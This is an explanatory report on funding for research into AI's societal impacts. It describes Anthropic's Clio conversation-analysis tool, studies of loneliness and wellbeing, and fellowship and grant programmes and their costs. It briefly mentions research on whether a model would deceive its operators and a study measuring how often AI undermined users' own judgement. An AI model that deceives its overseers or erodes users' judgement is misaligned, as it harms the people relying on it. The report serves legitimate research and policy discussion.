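# Funding research on the societal impacts of AI before harms occur

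## What is societal impacts research, and what are its supporters asking for?

Societal impacts research is the empirical study of how people use AI and how AI affects people, work and institutions. Researchers analyse records of chatbot conversations, survey and interview users, and run experiments in which some people give up AI for a while and others do not. Some of this work takes place at universities and government institutes, and some at AI companies (the firms that train advanced models), which hold the records of what their users do. Supporters want more of this research soon, and they ask AI companies, foundations and the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and organisations mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI) to fund more fellowships, residencies and grants. One of their main arguments is that funding a researcher costs little compared with repairing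 damage to people or institutions later.

A working definition of societal impacts research is the study of "how AI affects people, both individually and collectively", which is how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the work of its Societal Impacts team. The team measures Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, publishes its findings, and uses them in the company's models and products.

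Alignment research overlaps with societal impacts research but focuses on the model itself. Anthropic's Alignment team tries to understand the risks of AI models and to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". An alignment researcher might ask whether a model would deceive its operators, while a societal impacts researcher would ask how consulting even an honest model many times a day affects people.

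Misuse prevention is narrower than societal impacts research. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team in The Verge, reports that nearly every major AI company has a safety team for direct, obvious harms such as scams or bioweapons, and that the societal impacts team has a broader task. People who work on AI policy propose rules and argue for them, while societal impacts researchers supply evidence that may bear on those rules. Some groups do a little of both. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, the company's economists publish and fund research to help policymakers and the public prepare for economic change.

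Societal impacts research overlaps with other areas of AI research, such as alignment. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations to measure how often AI undermined users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. That is a societal impacts question on any reading of the definition, yet the company credits the study to its Alignment team. Any count of the field's researchers or funding therefore depends on whether it includes work like this.

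### Clio, a worked example

Before Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, Field writes, its team had tested models and tried to anticipate how people would use them. After the release, thousands of people, and later millions, were using Claude in ways the team could not see. Staff could not simply read the conversations, because they contained private and business matters, some of the content was distressing to review, and there were millions of messages a day.

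*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool the company built instead. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", uses Claude to read the conversations. For each conversation in a sample, Claude writes a short answer to a question such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings. Claude then reads examples from each group, writes a title and summary for it, and helps arrange the thousands of groups under broader headings. The analyst receives the organized topics without any transcripts.

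Four safeguards are meant to keep private details from the analyst. Claude is told to leave them out of the first short answer, and again out of the group summary. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. Claude then audits the group summaries and removes any that still contain private information about individuals or small organisations, such as a business of 15 people. These steps don't mathematically guarantee privacy, so Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no groups with private data. They also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented transcripts with known topics, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from this kind of output, suggests that privacy is still an open question.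 A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, excluding the cost of having people read the results.

Most of the uses Clio found in a million conversations were ordinary. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of the conversations, education for over 7%, and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%, according to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper.

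It also exposed misuse that nobody would have found by reading conversations one at a time. In late September 2024, Anthropic noticed a large group of conversations across many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the company's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. Other groups of conversations led staff to coordinated accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to people reselling access to Claude.

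When Anthropic uses Clio for this enforcement work, it drops the minimum group size and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The privacy results that Tamkin and colleagues report therefore apply only to Clio's use in research.

Clio also let the company check its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, treated that score as the truth, and compared it with how often the filters had flagged each group of conversations. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged job-seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

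Field reports that Anthropic then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and began working out how to watch for problems it could not yet name. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that it became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". McCain was describing his own employer's tool, so his comment is better evidence that the research reached the people who run the safeguards than that the safeguards now work well. The monitoring has continued. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from a single week, and found that about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting and that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002%.

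Clio cannot show what happens after a user closes the chat window, which Tamkin and colleagues count among its fundamental limits. The logs record a request for a cover letter, but not whether the applicant got the job or gradually forgot how to write cover letters. McCain told Field that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". Clio also misses rare events, even grave ones, because it works by finding many similar conversations, and it covers the users of only one company's chatbot.

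Other methods fill some of the gap. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. Such a link doesn't establish cause, but an experiment can provide better evidence. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and met more people in person, even though 84.4% of participants had named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help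 with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. Chatbot logs could not have shown this effect, because they don't record the conversations people would otherwise have had with each other.

### Fellowships, residencies and grants

A fellowship is a fixed-term paid place for a person to do research, usually with a mentor. A residency is a fixed-term place for an outside researcher to work inside a technical organisation, such as an AI company. A grant is money for a stated project that the recipient carries out in their own setting. Contracts vary a good deal, but the usual pattern looks like this:

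| | Who employs the researcher | Who picks the question | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | The programme or a host institution, for a fixed term | The fellow, with a mentor | The fellow and mentor, unless the host reviews its staff's papers |
| Residency | The host, or the home institution during a leave | The researcher and the host together | The host, at least for anything that draws on its data |
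| Grant | The researcher's existing employer | The researcher, within the funder's theme | The researcher |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, awards grants through its Systemic AI Safety Grants programme, which invites researchers at any career stage to propose their own projects. The Kavli Foundation, which funds basic science, supports fellowships. Smith's *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries* describes how the foundation pays for Civic Science Fellows at places such as the Berman Institute at Johns Hopkins University, so that the fellow's host is neither the funder nor an AI company.

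Residencies appeal to researchers because they give access to data on real use. A handful of companies hold most of this data, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. Outsiders can read the companies' published analyses, which often address the company's questions rather than the outsiders', or study public datasets, which lean towards casual use. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Societal Impacts team, told Field that he values access to data he could not otherwise study. But residents have less independence. Field notes that the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval, in contrast with the universities and nonprofits most of its members came from.

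The bundle can be split up. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic ran the data collection, and the groups did the analysis. The researchers didn't have to take jobs at Anthropic, but the company still held the raw data and ran the only tool that could query it. For a researcher who needs usage data, the terms of access may matter more than whether the funding is a fellowship or a grant.

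### The case for paying now

The request for more of these places appears in its barest form in *Societal impacts research has no timeline*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI safety community. Its author borrows Anthropic's definition of the field and addresses people with short timelines, meaning those who believe that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. Such people, the author thinks, mistake societal impacts research for a project that only makes sense if AI comes slowly, and so they undervalue it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

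1. Societal impacts research matters whether powerful AI arrives in three months or in thirty years. If it arrives soon the case gets stronger, because people have less time to adapt.
2. The research should go on alongside AI development.
3. There should therefore be more opportunities to do it, in the form of fellowships, residencies or grants.
4. Besides, the marginal cost of the research, meaning what one more place or grant costs, is small today, whereas "picking up the pieces" later would carry an "incalculable" cost.

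The author also responds to the objection that the research will happen on its own if AI goes well. The author agrees that it might, but says this is probably not the most effective route, and that leaving the research to chance looks from the outside like a lack of concern.

The post is a few paragraphs long and gives no figures for the price of a fellowship or the cost of repair. Its comparison relies heavily on the word "incalculable". A cost that nobody can estimate may be enormous, but it is hard to weigh against a budget. Studies done now would save something only if they led somebody to act differently and that reduced the later damage, which the post assumes but does not state.

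The author acknowledges that the argument covers only worlds in which AI goes well and transforms society fast. It sets aside the worlds that many readers with short timelines fear most, and whether those readers should fund this research is a separate dispute. The restriction also makes the talk of picking up pieces a little odd, since there would be nothing to repair if AI went well in every respect. "Goes well" presumably means "without catastrophe", which leaves room for lost jobs, lonelier users and weakened institutions.

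Funders have made similar cases. When the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, launched its grants programme, it wanted to prepare for continued rapid progress in AI and much wider adoption over the following two to five years. It asked for research on the risks of AI used in sectors such as education, healthcare and finance, so that governments and others could address critical risks "before they become severe harms".

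The Kavli Foundation would start even earlier. It supported a study by the Danish Board of Technology, which found that the public has historically become involved in questions about science and technology at the point of application or later, including after something had become controversial. Smith considers most philanthropy on AI necessary but similarly reactive, and describes two Kavli centres, at Berkeley and Cambridge, where scientists, social scientists, philosophers and members of the public discuss implications closer to the moment of discovery. Anthropic makes a milder complaint in its wellbeing study, that researchers often began studying smartphones, video games and social media well after people had built them into daily life.

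*Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest explanation of why early attention might be cheaper as well as more prudent. It calls for social scientists to be involved from the first idea for a model to its retirement. If the company that trains a model ignores a bias in its training data (only 19% of Wikipedia's biographies, for instance, are about women), every business that builds on the model is left to deal with the bias itself, and those that do so spend time and money that less scrupulous competitors save. Correcting the bias at the source would spare them all this work, though Davies and colleagues warn that techniques for removing bias are not a complete cure.

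These supporters mean different things by "early". Kavli's centres take up a discovery before anyone has a product to use, when there is nothing to measure and discussion is the only available method. The UK institute and Anthropic's researchers mean early in a product's spread, when it already has users to study. Only the second kind of work is societal impacts research in the strict sense, and the success or failure of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

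## Who pays for this research now?

The AI industry now offers the largest sums for studying what AI does to people and institutions. In 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare the economy for AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose wealth comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to economic work of several kinds. Governments and older charities also pay, though often for activities other than research. The announced funding totals well over a billion dollars, but much of that is for medicine, community organisations and help for workers. Outside researchers can apply for much less, and those without an institution can apply for very little.

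### AI companies

In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Societal Impacts team into the Anthropic Institute, along with its Economic Research team and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI models can do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute, and the company is adding groups on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system. The first hires included Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, whose position is close to a residency in the sense used here. Anthropic announced no budget for the Institute, so outsiders cannot compare its size with that of the grant programmes.

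Only part of the Institute's work is societal impacts research. Two of the four areas in the agenda that Anthropic published in May 2026 fit the definition well. One covers the spread of AI through the economy, including how professions will train senior staff if AI takes over the junior tasks. The other covers AI in everyday use, including whether a population that consults the same few models starts to believe and write the same things. The remaining two areas, security threats and AI that speeds up AI research, are closer to what the safety community already funds under other names.

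Outsiders can join this work through Anthropic's four-month fellowship. The May 2026 posting offered $3,850 a week, mentors from the company and a budget for computing. Fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada and must live there during the programme, because Anthropic does not sponsor their visas. One of the fellowship's five tracks covers economics and societal impacts, and the other four are technical, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a trade-press article from Built In.

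According to the fellowship posting, Anthropic looks for fluent Python programmers with a strong background in computer science, mathematics or physics, and treats experience in economics or policy as a bonus. It encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply, but a sociologist who works mainly through interviews would be an unusual candidate. Fellows also work mostly with tools and data from outside the company, such as open-source models, so they don't necessarily get access to records of how people use Claude.

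When Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, it offered quick awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research on AI's economic effects. It planned to make 20 to 50 of them, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, so the awards would have totaled at most $2.5 million. They suited people early in their careers, and Anthropic welcomed PhD students. Each award came with $5,000 in credit for using Claude, and Anthropic asked for findings within six months. It has since closed applications.

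In July 2026 the company announced a fund eighty times that size. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets aside $200 million, mainly for projects costing $5 million to $30 million, enough for about seven to forty of them. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply from any country. Individuals can lead a project only through an institution, and the fund makes no direct grants below $1 million. Anthropic said it dropped small grants because it thinks it can have the most effect through large, ambitious projects, and because its staff found it hard to manage many small grants at once. It would consider paying a partner to run a set of small pilots, so some small projects may still get money. By late November 2026 the programme's web page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, presented only the large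 fund.

The purpose of the funding changed along with its size. The 2025 awards paid for measurement, such as tracking how many workers move between occupations as AI use grows. The 2026 fund pays mostly for trials of possible remedies, including retraining schemes, changes to unemployment insurance, guaranteed jobs and long-running unconditional incomes. These trials are expensive because participants receive the benefit under study. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for two years would cost $24 million in payments alone. Much of the $200 million may therefore go to participants rather than research posts. The trials are still valuable because governments will need to know which remedies work, but they differ from the studies of AI use that the field's supporters usually have in mind.

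OpenAI has made much smaller grants from its own funds. The 14 projects in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) share $1 million, or about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credit for using the company's models. More than 400 people and organisations applied. Most of the winners are designing policy. For example, the Tax Foundation is assessing how governments could raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits, and the Progressive Policy Institute is designing a "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes. A hospital in São Paulo will test an AI system for organising patient records. Several projects will be useful to people who study AI's effects, but few set out to measure those effects. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

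OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announces $5 million in grants, the clearest example of company money for societal impacts research outside economics. The grants support studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, including their friendships, emotional development and wellbeing, and of which safeguards help. A single project can receive up to $1 million, so there may be as few as five. Researchers in any country could apply, including those with substantial relevant experience but no institution, and OpenAI gave priority to countries where many people use AI. The company funds these grants itself, separately from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* describes another $2 million, added in November 2026, for an international research network on AI and children. That money will help build shared tools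 for measuring risks and opportunities.

Other large technology firms began funding this research earlier. In 2023, Microsoft Research funded fellowships for outside scholars, which Social Media Collective, one of its own research groups, described in the post *announcing AI & Society fellowships, sponsored by MSR*. The fellows received unrestricted gifts and could collaborate with Microsoft's researchers on one of thirteen topics, including AI in organisations and how to measure the harms of AI systems. Google's charitable arm created a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities the same year. Both programmes date from the first months of the ChatGPT boom, so they are weak evidence of what either company would pay for today.

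### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is very large, but research on AI's effects is a small part of what it does. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in shares of OpenAI's for-profit business, according to the Chinese business news site TMTPost, which reported on the foundation's tax filing. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025, but in the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars.

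The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, had promised spending on this scale in March. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four areas: medicine, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience", and community programmes. News coverage of a pledge like this can leave the impression of a billion dollars for studying AI's impact, so it is worth separating out the parts that are something else:

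- Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. One project will help predict how the body absorbs new drugs.
- The 163 American nonprofits in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) share $50 million. They include a New York group that helps renters facing eviction and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.
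- A $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services.

None of these is mainly a study of AI's effects on people, though all of them may do good and the recipients will learn something about AI by using it.

The research money is in two other places. The larger is the economic programme that the foundation announced in May 2026. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divide the programme's initial $250 million between measuring economic change, helping workers and communities through it, and testing new ways to share the gains. The measurement money would pay for societal impacts research in the full sense: independent forecasts, better statistics on wages, employment and moves between jobs, and updates to the databases that record which tasks each occupation involves. Support for workers includes services, such as easier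 access to unemployment insurance, rather than just research, although the foundation wants this support rigorously evaluated.

Siddarth and Zaremba do not say how much each part will receive. An equal split would put about $83 million into measurement. They expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. In October the OpenAI Foundation listed three priority programmes on its website, for life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy, with no separate heading for jobs or the economy. The commitment may well be intact under another heading, but it is too early for researchers to rely on it for their salaries.

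The AI resilience programme is the other possible source. In his update, Taylor listed research on children and young people among the programme's first topics, along with biosecurity and the safety of AI models. He gave no figure for the research on children.

### The AI safety community

Funders in the safety community have paid for some of this research, usually as a sideline to work on severe risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, ran an AI and Society Fellowship from June to August 2026 for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields. Fellows chose their own questions and did not need to have researched AI before. CAIS paid them a stipend, covered their flights, and worked with a sponsor to obtain visas for those who could not already work in the US. By contrast, scholars could not take up an Anthropic fellowship without first getting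 permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

CAIS wanted research on how advanced AI may change the distribution of wealth and power, and on which institutions could respond, with early results within three to six months. This work is more speculative than counting what people ask chatbots, and a law professor could meet the requirements with an article based only on argument. The fellowship was the first of its kind at CAIS, though it followed a similar one for philosophers in 2023, and one summer's cohort is a small base for a field.

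In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, called for proposals to study and forecast the real-world impacts of systems built from large language models. Now called Coefficient Giving, it funds AI policy work as well as technical research. Its largest open call for AI research in 2025 offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety.

Training programmes in this community also admit some people whose projects count as societal impacts research. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers three-month fellowships, and MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, takes people working on governance as well as a larger technical group. Either might accept a project on AI and employment, but it would compete with proposals on export controls or model evaluations, and most of the selectors would have come to AI through concern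 about catastrophe.

### Governments and charities

The UK government has paid for work that comes closer to the definition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. Universities, businesses and nonprofits in the UK and abroad could apply. One project examines how workplaces can counter the risks of AI, another how wearable devices with built-in AI might compromise people's privacy, and a third how AI agents might be used in judicial decisions. Other projects are in computer science, such as a framework for keeping data confidential while a model processes it, so less than £4 million went to societal impacts research.

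These were seed grants for about a year of work. The institute's next large research fund, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million for technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. That is nearly four times the most the institute could have spent on systemic safety.

BRAID, a British programme on responsible AI led by the University of Edinburgh, funds arts and humanities scholars with public money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council. In *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September*, Pirie (2026) announced a new cohort of research fellowships, some on problems set by BRAID and others on questions from the academics themselves, but gave no sums. The same round included commissions for artists and a competition to make festivals more accessible to deaf people, so BRAID's money also has to cover work other than research.

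The biggest charitable effort outside the AI industry is Humanity AI (2026), an American initiative in which ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, plan to give $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, more than enough to change the field if the foundations spent it on research. So far they have shown more interest in action than in research. In September 2026, Humanity AI offered US nonprofits $10 million for projects in education, work and the arts, and its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) says that communities should define the goals and drive the work. The call would allow a teachers' union to use a grant to survey its members about AI or to campaign against a product.

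Smaller charities sometimes fund research more directly. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, has given grants to 12 scholars for five projects on technology, workers and competition. Their subjects include how American firms use generative AI. These are ordinary academic grants, of the kind Anthropic has just stopped making.

American social scientists would normally look to the federal government for this money, but it has become a less dependable source. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university social science, cancelled more than a thousand grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress refused to cut it that much. Researchers who lost grants midway still had good reason to look for private funders, and in the study of AI the ones with the most money are AI companies and their charities.

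### Who is still short of money

The programmes with published terms compare as follows. The sums cover different periods and often include work other than research, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Funder | Programme | Sum | Who may apply | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Institute fellowship | $3,850 a week for four months, plus computing | People with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | Economics, policy, security and society |
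| Anthropic | Economic Futures awards (closed) | $10,000–$50,000 each | Economists, data scientists, PhD students | Economic effects of AI |
| Anthropic | Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million, mostly in grants of $5–30 million | Institutions in any country | Economic remedies |
| OpenAI | Policy grants (awarded) | $1 million for 14 projects, plus credits | People and organisations | Economic policy and resilience |
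| OpenAI | Teen development grants (closed) | $5 million, up to $1 million each | Researchers in any country | Effects on ages 13–17 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Economic futures | $250 million at first | Outside organisations | Measurement, worker support, pilots |
| CAIS | AI and Society Fellowship (2026 run over) | Stipend and flights for three months | Scholars in economics, law, international relations and similar fields | Institutions and advanced AI |
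| UK AI Security Institute | Systemic AI Safety Grants (awarded) | Up to £200,000 each for 20 projects | Universities, businesses and nonprofits, UK and abroad | AI in workplaces, services and infrastructure |
| BRAID | Research Fellowships | Not announced | Arts and humanities researchers | Responsible AI |
| Humanity AI | Open call | $10 million | US nonprofits | Community-led projects |

Economics is no longer a neglected part of the field. Even if most of Anthropic's $200 million goes to the participants in its trials, economists will have more private money for studying AI than in 2025, when the company planned to give at most $2.5 million in total in research awards. They may next struggle to find enough teams able to run a $20 million experiment.

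Subjects outside economics still receive little funding. Anthropic's economic fund alone is nearly thirty times the $7 million that OpenAI has offered for research on children and teenagers, the best-funded of these subjects. None of the programmes above is dedicated to the effects of AI on adults' loneliness, on how people form beliefs, or on courts and newspapers. Researchers can study these things under a broader heading, as the British project on judicial decisions does, or by joining a company interested in the answer. The obvious explanation for the imbalance is that politicians ask AI companies about lost jobs more often than about any other harm. But Zhao and colleagues' finding on loneliness suggests that political attention isn't a good guide to where the unknowns are.

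Funding for technical safety offers a useful but rough comparison. The two technical calls mentioned above, from Open Philanthropy and the UK institute, came to about $60 million in 2025. The UK's systemic grants and OpenAI's money for research on young people add up to around $12 million, a fifth as much, and some of the British projects are technical too. Including economics reverses the comparison, because Anthropic's fund is several times larger than both technical calls together. These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff, which may well be the largest item on both sides. The companies don't publish that spending in a form that would allow a comparison.

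Funding has become harder for individuals to get, even though the total has risen. In 2025, a doctoral student who needed $30,000 for a good idea could have applied to Anthropic. In late 2026, the same student would need to win a fellowship, find a university willing to include the project in a much larger proposal, or wait for another call like OpenAI's on teenagers. Institutions can also support a researcher during the months between application and payment, which a person between jobs usually can't cover alone.

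There is some evidence that good proposals go unfunded. OpenAI supported at most 3.5% of its applicants and the UK institute under 7%, but low success rates are little evidence on their own, because a well-publicised call attracts weak applications. The British figures are more informative, since outside reviewers first reduced more than 300 applications to 82. The institute funded 20 of those and turned down 62 that had passed one round of expert review. Funding all 62 at the maximum grant would have cost £12.4 million. The final panel may have had sound reasons to reject many of them, but funding even half would have more than doubled the programme.

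Where researchers are based affects their access to funding nearly as much as what they study. Humanity AI's call is open only to American nonprofits, and Anthropic's fellows must live in one of three rich countries. The large grants are formally more open. Anthropic accepts proposals from anywhere for its research fund, though it describes its list of topics as "somewhat US-centric". OpenAI's 14 policy grants included recipients in Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, but no organisations in Africa or South Asia. Siddarth and Zaremba call economic evaluations in low- and middle-income countries "especially urgent", and those evaluations could do a lot to fill this geographic gap if the foundation pays for them.

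Nearly all the new money depends on two firms. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, and Anthropic closed its small awards about a year after opening them. A young researcher considering a career in this subject has reason to worry about what either firm will fund in 2029.

The extra fellowships, residencies and grants that supporters ask for are therefore now needed in only part of the field. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have already promised most of what another large fund for labour economics would add. Grants of $10,000 to $200,000 would do more, especially for people outside economics, outside large institutions, or outside the US and UK.

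## What does one more fellow or grant cost?

One more fellow costs roughly $25,000 to $130,000 for three or four months of work, and many small grants cost about the same. These sums are small for funders that have committed hundreds of millions of dollars, so the LessWrong post is right that one more place costs little money. This holds only while a programme has mentors, reviewers and access to data to spare, and a growing programme can run out of all of these before it runs out of money.

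The marginal cost of one more fellow can be far below or far above the average cost. Suppose a programme spends $500,000 on staff and an office, and $60,000 on each of 20 fellows. The average cost is $85,000 per fellow, but a 21st adds only $60,000, because the staff and office are already there. If the programme has to hire a second manager for $150,000 to take the 21st fellow, that fellow adds $210,000.

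### A four-month place at Anthropic

Anthropic's fellowship in economics and policy, for example, pays a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months (about 17.3 weeks). Anthropic also budgets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over the four months. The total so far is about $127,000.

Fellows also receive benefits, which vary by country, and can use shared workspaces in Berkeley or London. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace, manages the applications and interviews. Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays for any of this. Mentoring adds about $17,000 if a mentor's time is worth $500,000 a year and the fellow gets half a day of it each week.

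Anthropic recoups some of this cost through recruitment. Its fellows programme gives it a four-month trial of people it might hire, and 25–50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer. A foundation that spent the same $127,000 would get only the research.

The computing budget suits experiments on AI models better than it suits social science. Anthropic offered its technical safety fellows the same $15,000 a month. For early 2027, MATS, the AI safety training programme, offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing and other fellows up to $8,000. Even $8,000 is more than many studies of AI use would need. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, $15,000 would pay for about 300 runs, each analysing 100,000 conversations.

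A social scientist may need the money for participants instead. Paying $50 to each of 625 people, the number in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, would cost about $31,000. With that and $5,000 for computing, the place would cost about $103,000 rather than $127,000. Travel and translation for interviews in several countries could raise the cost again. Anthropic pays for "other research expenses" besides computing but gives no figure for them.

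### Cheaper places, and grants

Most other programmes pay less. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) offered $25,000 for 12 weeks in San Francisco, plus travel and two meals a day. Fellows had to cover other relocation costs from the stipend, though the center would consider extra help in exceptional cases. *CHT’s Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship*, from the Center for Humane Technology, pays three people $30,000 each for six months of remote work at 15 hours a week. One of its subjects is what happens to human thinking when hundreds of millions of people rely on the same few models. The three stipends total $90,000, which is less than the cost of one place at Anthropic.

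MATS has published a marginal cost. While raising money for its 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd wrote that "each additional fellow costs $40.8k". In an earlier appeal, for summer 2025, he gave a figure of $35,000. According to MATS, a fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, which leaves $13,800 for everything else. Twelve weeks of housing, meals and travel would use up most of that, so the $40,800 probably includes little staff time. It may also be out of date. Under the 2027 terms, the stipend and maximum computing budget alone come to about $40,000 for a non-technical fellow and at least $60,000 for a technical one. About three quarters of fellows also go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so funding one more fellow may also create demand for a much longer placement.

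Grants look cheap partly because somebody else often pays the researcher. Anthropic's former awards of $10,000 to $50,000 were for data, assistants and other direct research costs. A professor with a salary could do a good deal with $30,000, but someone without one could not live on it for long while also running a study. OpenAI's policy grants each include about $71,000 in cash, plus credit. The credit costs OpenAI only the computing that recipients use, so its face value probably overstates its cost to the company.

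The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants have the highest total cost of the options here, at up to £200,000, but they pay for about a year of work, often by two or three lead researchers. The maximum works out to about £17,000 a month.

| Place or grant | Length | Published cost | Per month | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | About $127,000 with computing | About $32,000 | Benefits, workspace, selection, mentors |
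| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks | $40,800 for one more fellow | About $15,000 | Probably most staff time |
| Center for AI Safety fellowship | 12 weeks | $25,000 stipend | About $9,000 | Flights, meals, staff |
| Center for Humane Technology fellowship | 6 months, part-time | $30,000 stipend | $5,000 | Staff |
| OpenAI policy grant | 6 months | About $71,000 on average | About $12,000 | Model credits, selection |
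| UK AI Security Institute seed grant | About a year | Up to £200,000 | Up to £17,000 | Selection |

### What runs out before the money

The most obvious limit on the number of fellows is the number of mentors. For its economics and policy fellows, Anthropic named five potential mentors, including Jack Clark, who also runs the Institute. If each took two fellows, there would be room for only ten, even with a larger stipend budget. Other staff can do some of a mentor's work. At MATS, research managers hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. But they can't easily replace someone who knows which questions about AI and work are worth spending four months on.

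Data access takes staff time too. A fourth group in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers would have given the same staff more data to collect, since nobody else could query the company's records. Researchers who use public datasets or run their own surveys don't need that staff time, so they are much easier to add.

Choosing whom to fund also takes a lot of time. The UK institute's call used more than 150 outside reviewers, and then an expert panel, to choose 20 projects. If each reviewer gave two days, they spent at least 300 days in total, or 15 for every project funded. Applicants spend time too, and it appears in nobody's budget. If each of the more than 400 applicants for OpenAI's policy grants spent 20 hours on a proposal, they spent more than 8,000 hours in total. At $50 an hour, that is more than $400,000 of work to compete for $1 million in cash.

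However, a funder has already paid for the reviewing by the time it announces its winners, so the next-best proposals are unusually cheap to fund. OpenAI could have doubled its cash grants for another $1 million without issuing a new call, provided the next 14 proposals were good enough. The UK institute could have funded more projects from the 62 it shortlisted but turned down. A supporter who wants more research quickly would do better to ask existing funders for the proposals they narrowly rejected than to start a new competition.

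MATS has tried to make selection cheaper by using AI. It had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of its admissions data. A language model graded the first two rounds, and mentors or their teams ranked the roughly 600 applicants who reached the third. The analysis found that in three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test helped applicants get in but had almost no relation to those ratings.

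These results cover only people whom MATS admitted, so reviewing may still screen out unsuitable applicants. Mentors almost never picked applicants with the lowest third-round scores. But the results suggest that reviewers can't reliably tell the 120th-best applicant from the 140th, and that a funder gains little from long deliberation over its last few places. If so, the next fellow need not be noticeably worse than the last one admitted. MATS put about 63 more applicants on its waiting list. At Kidd's price, admitting them all would have cost about $2.6 million, if mentors had had time for them.

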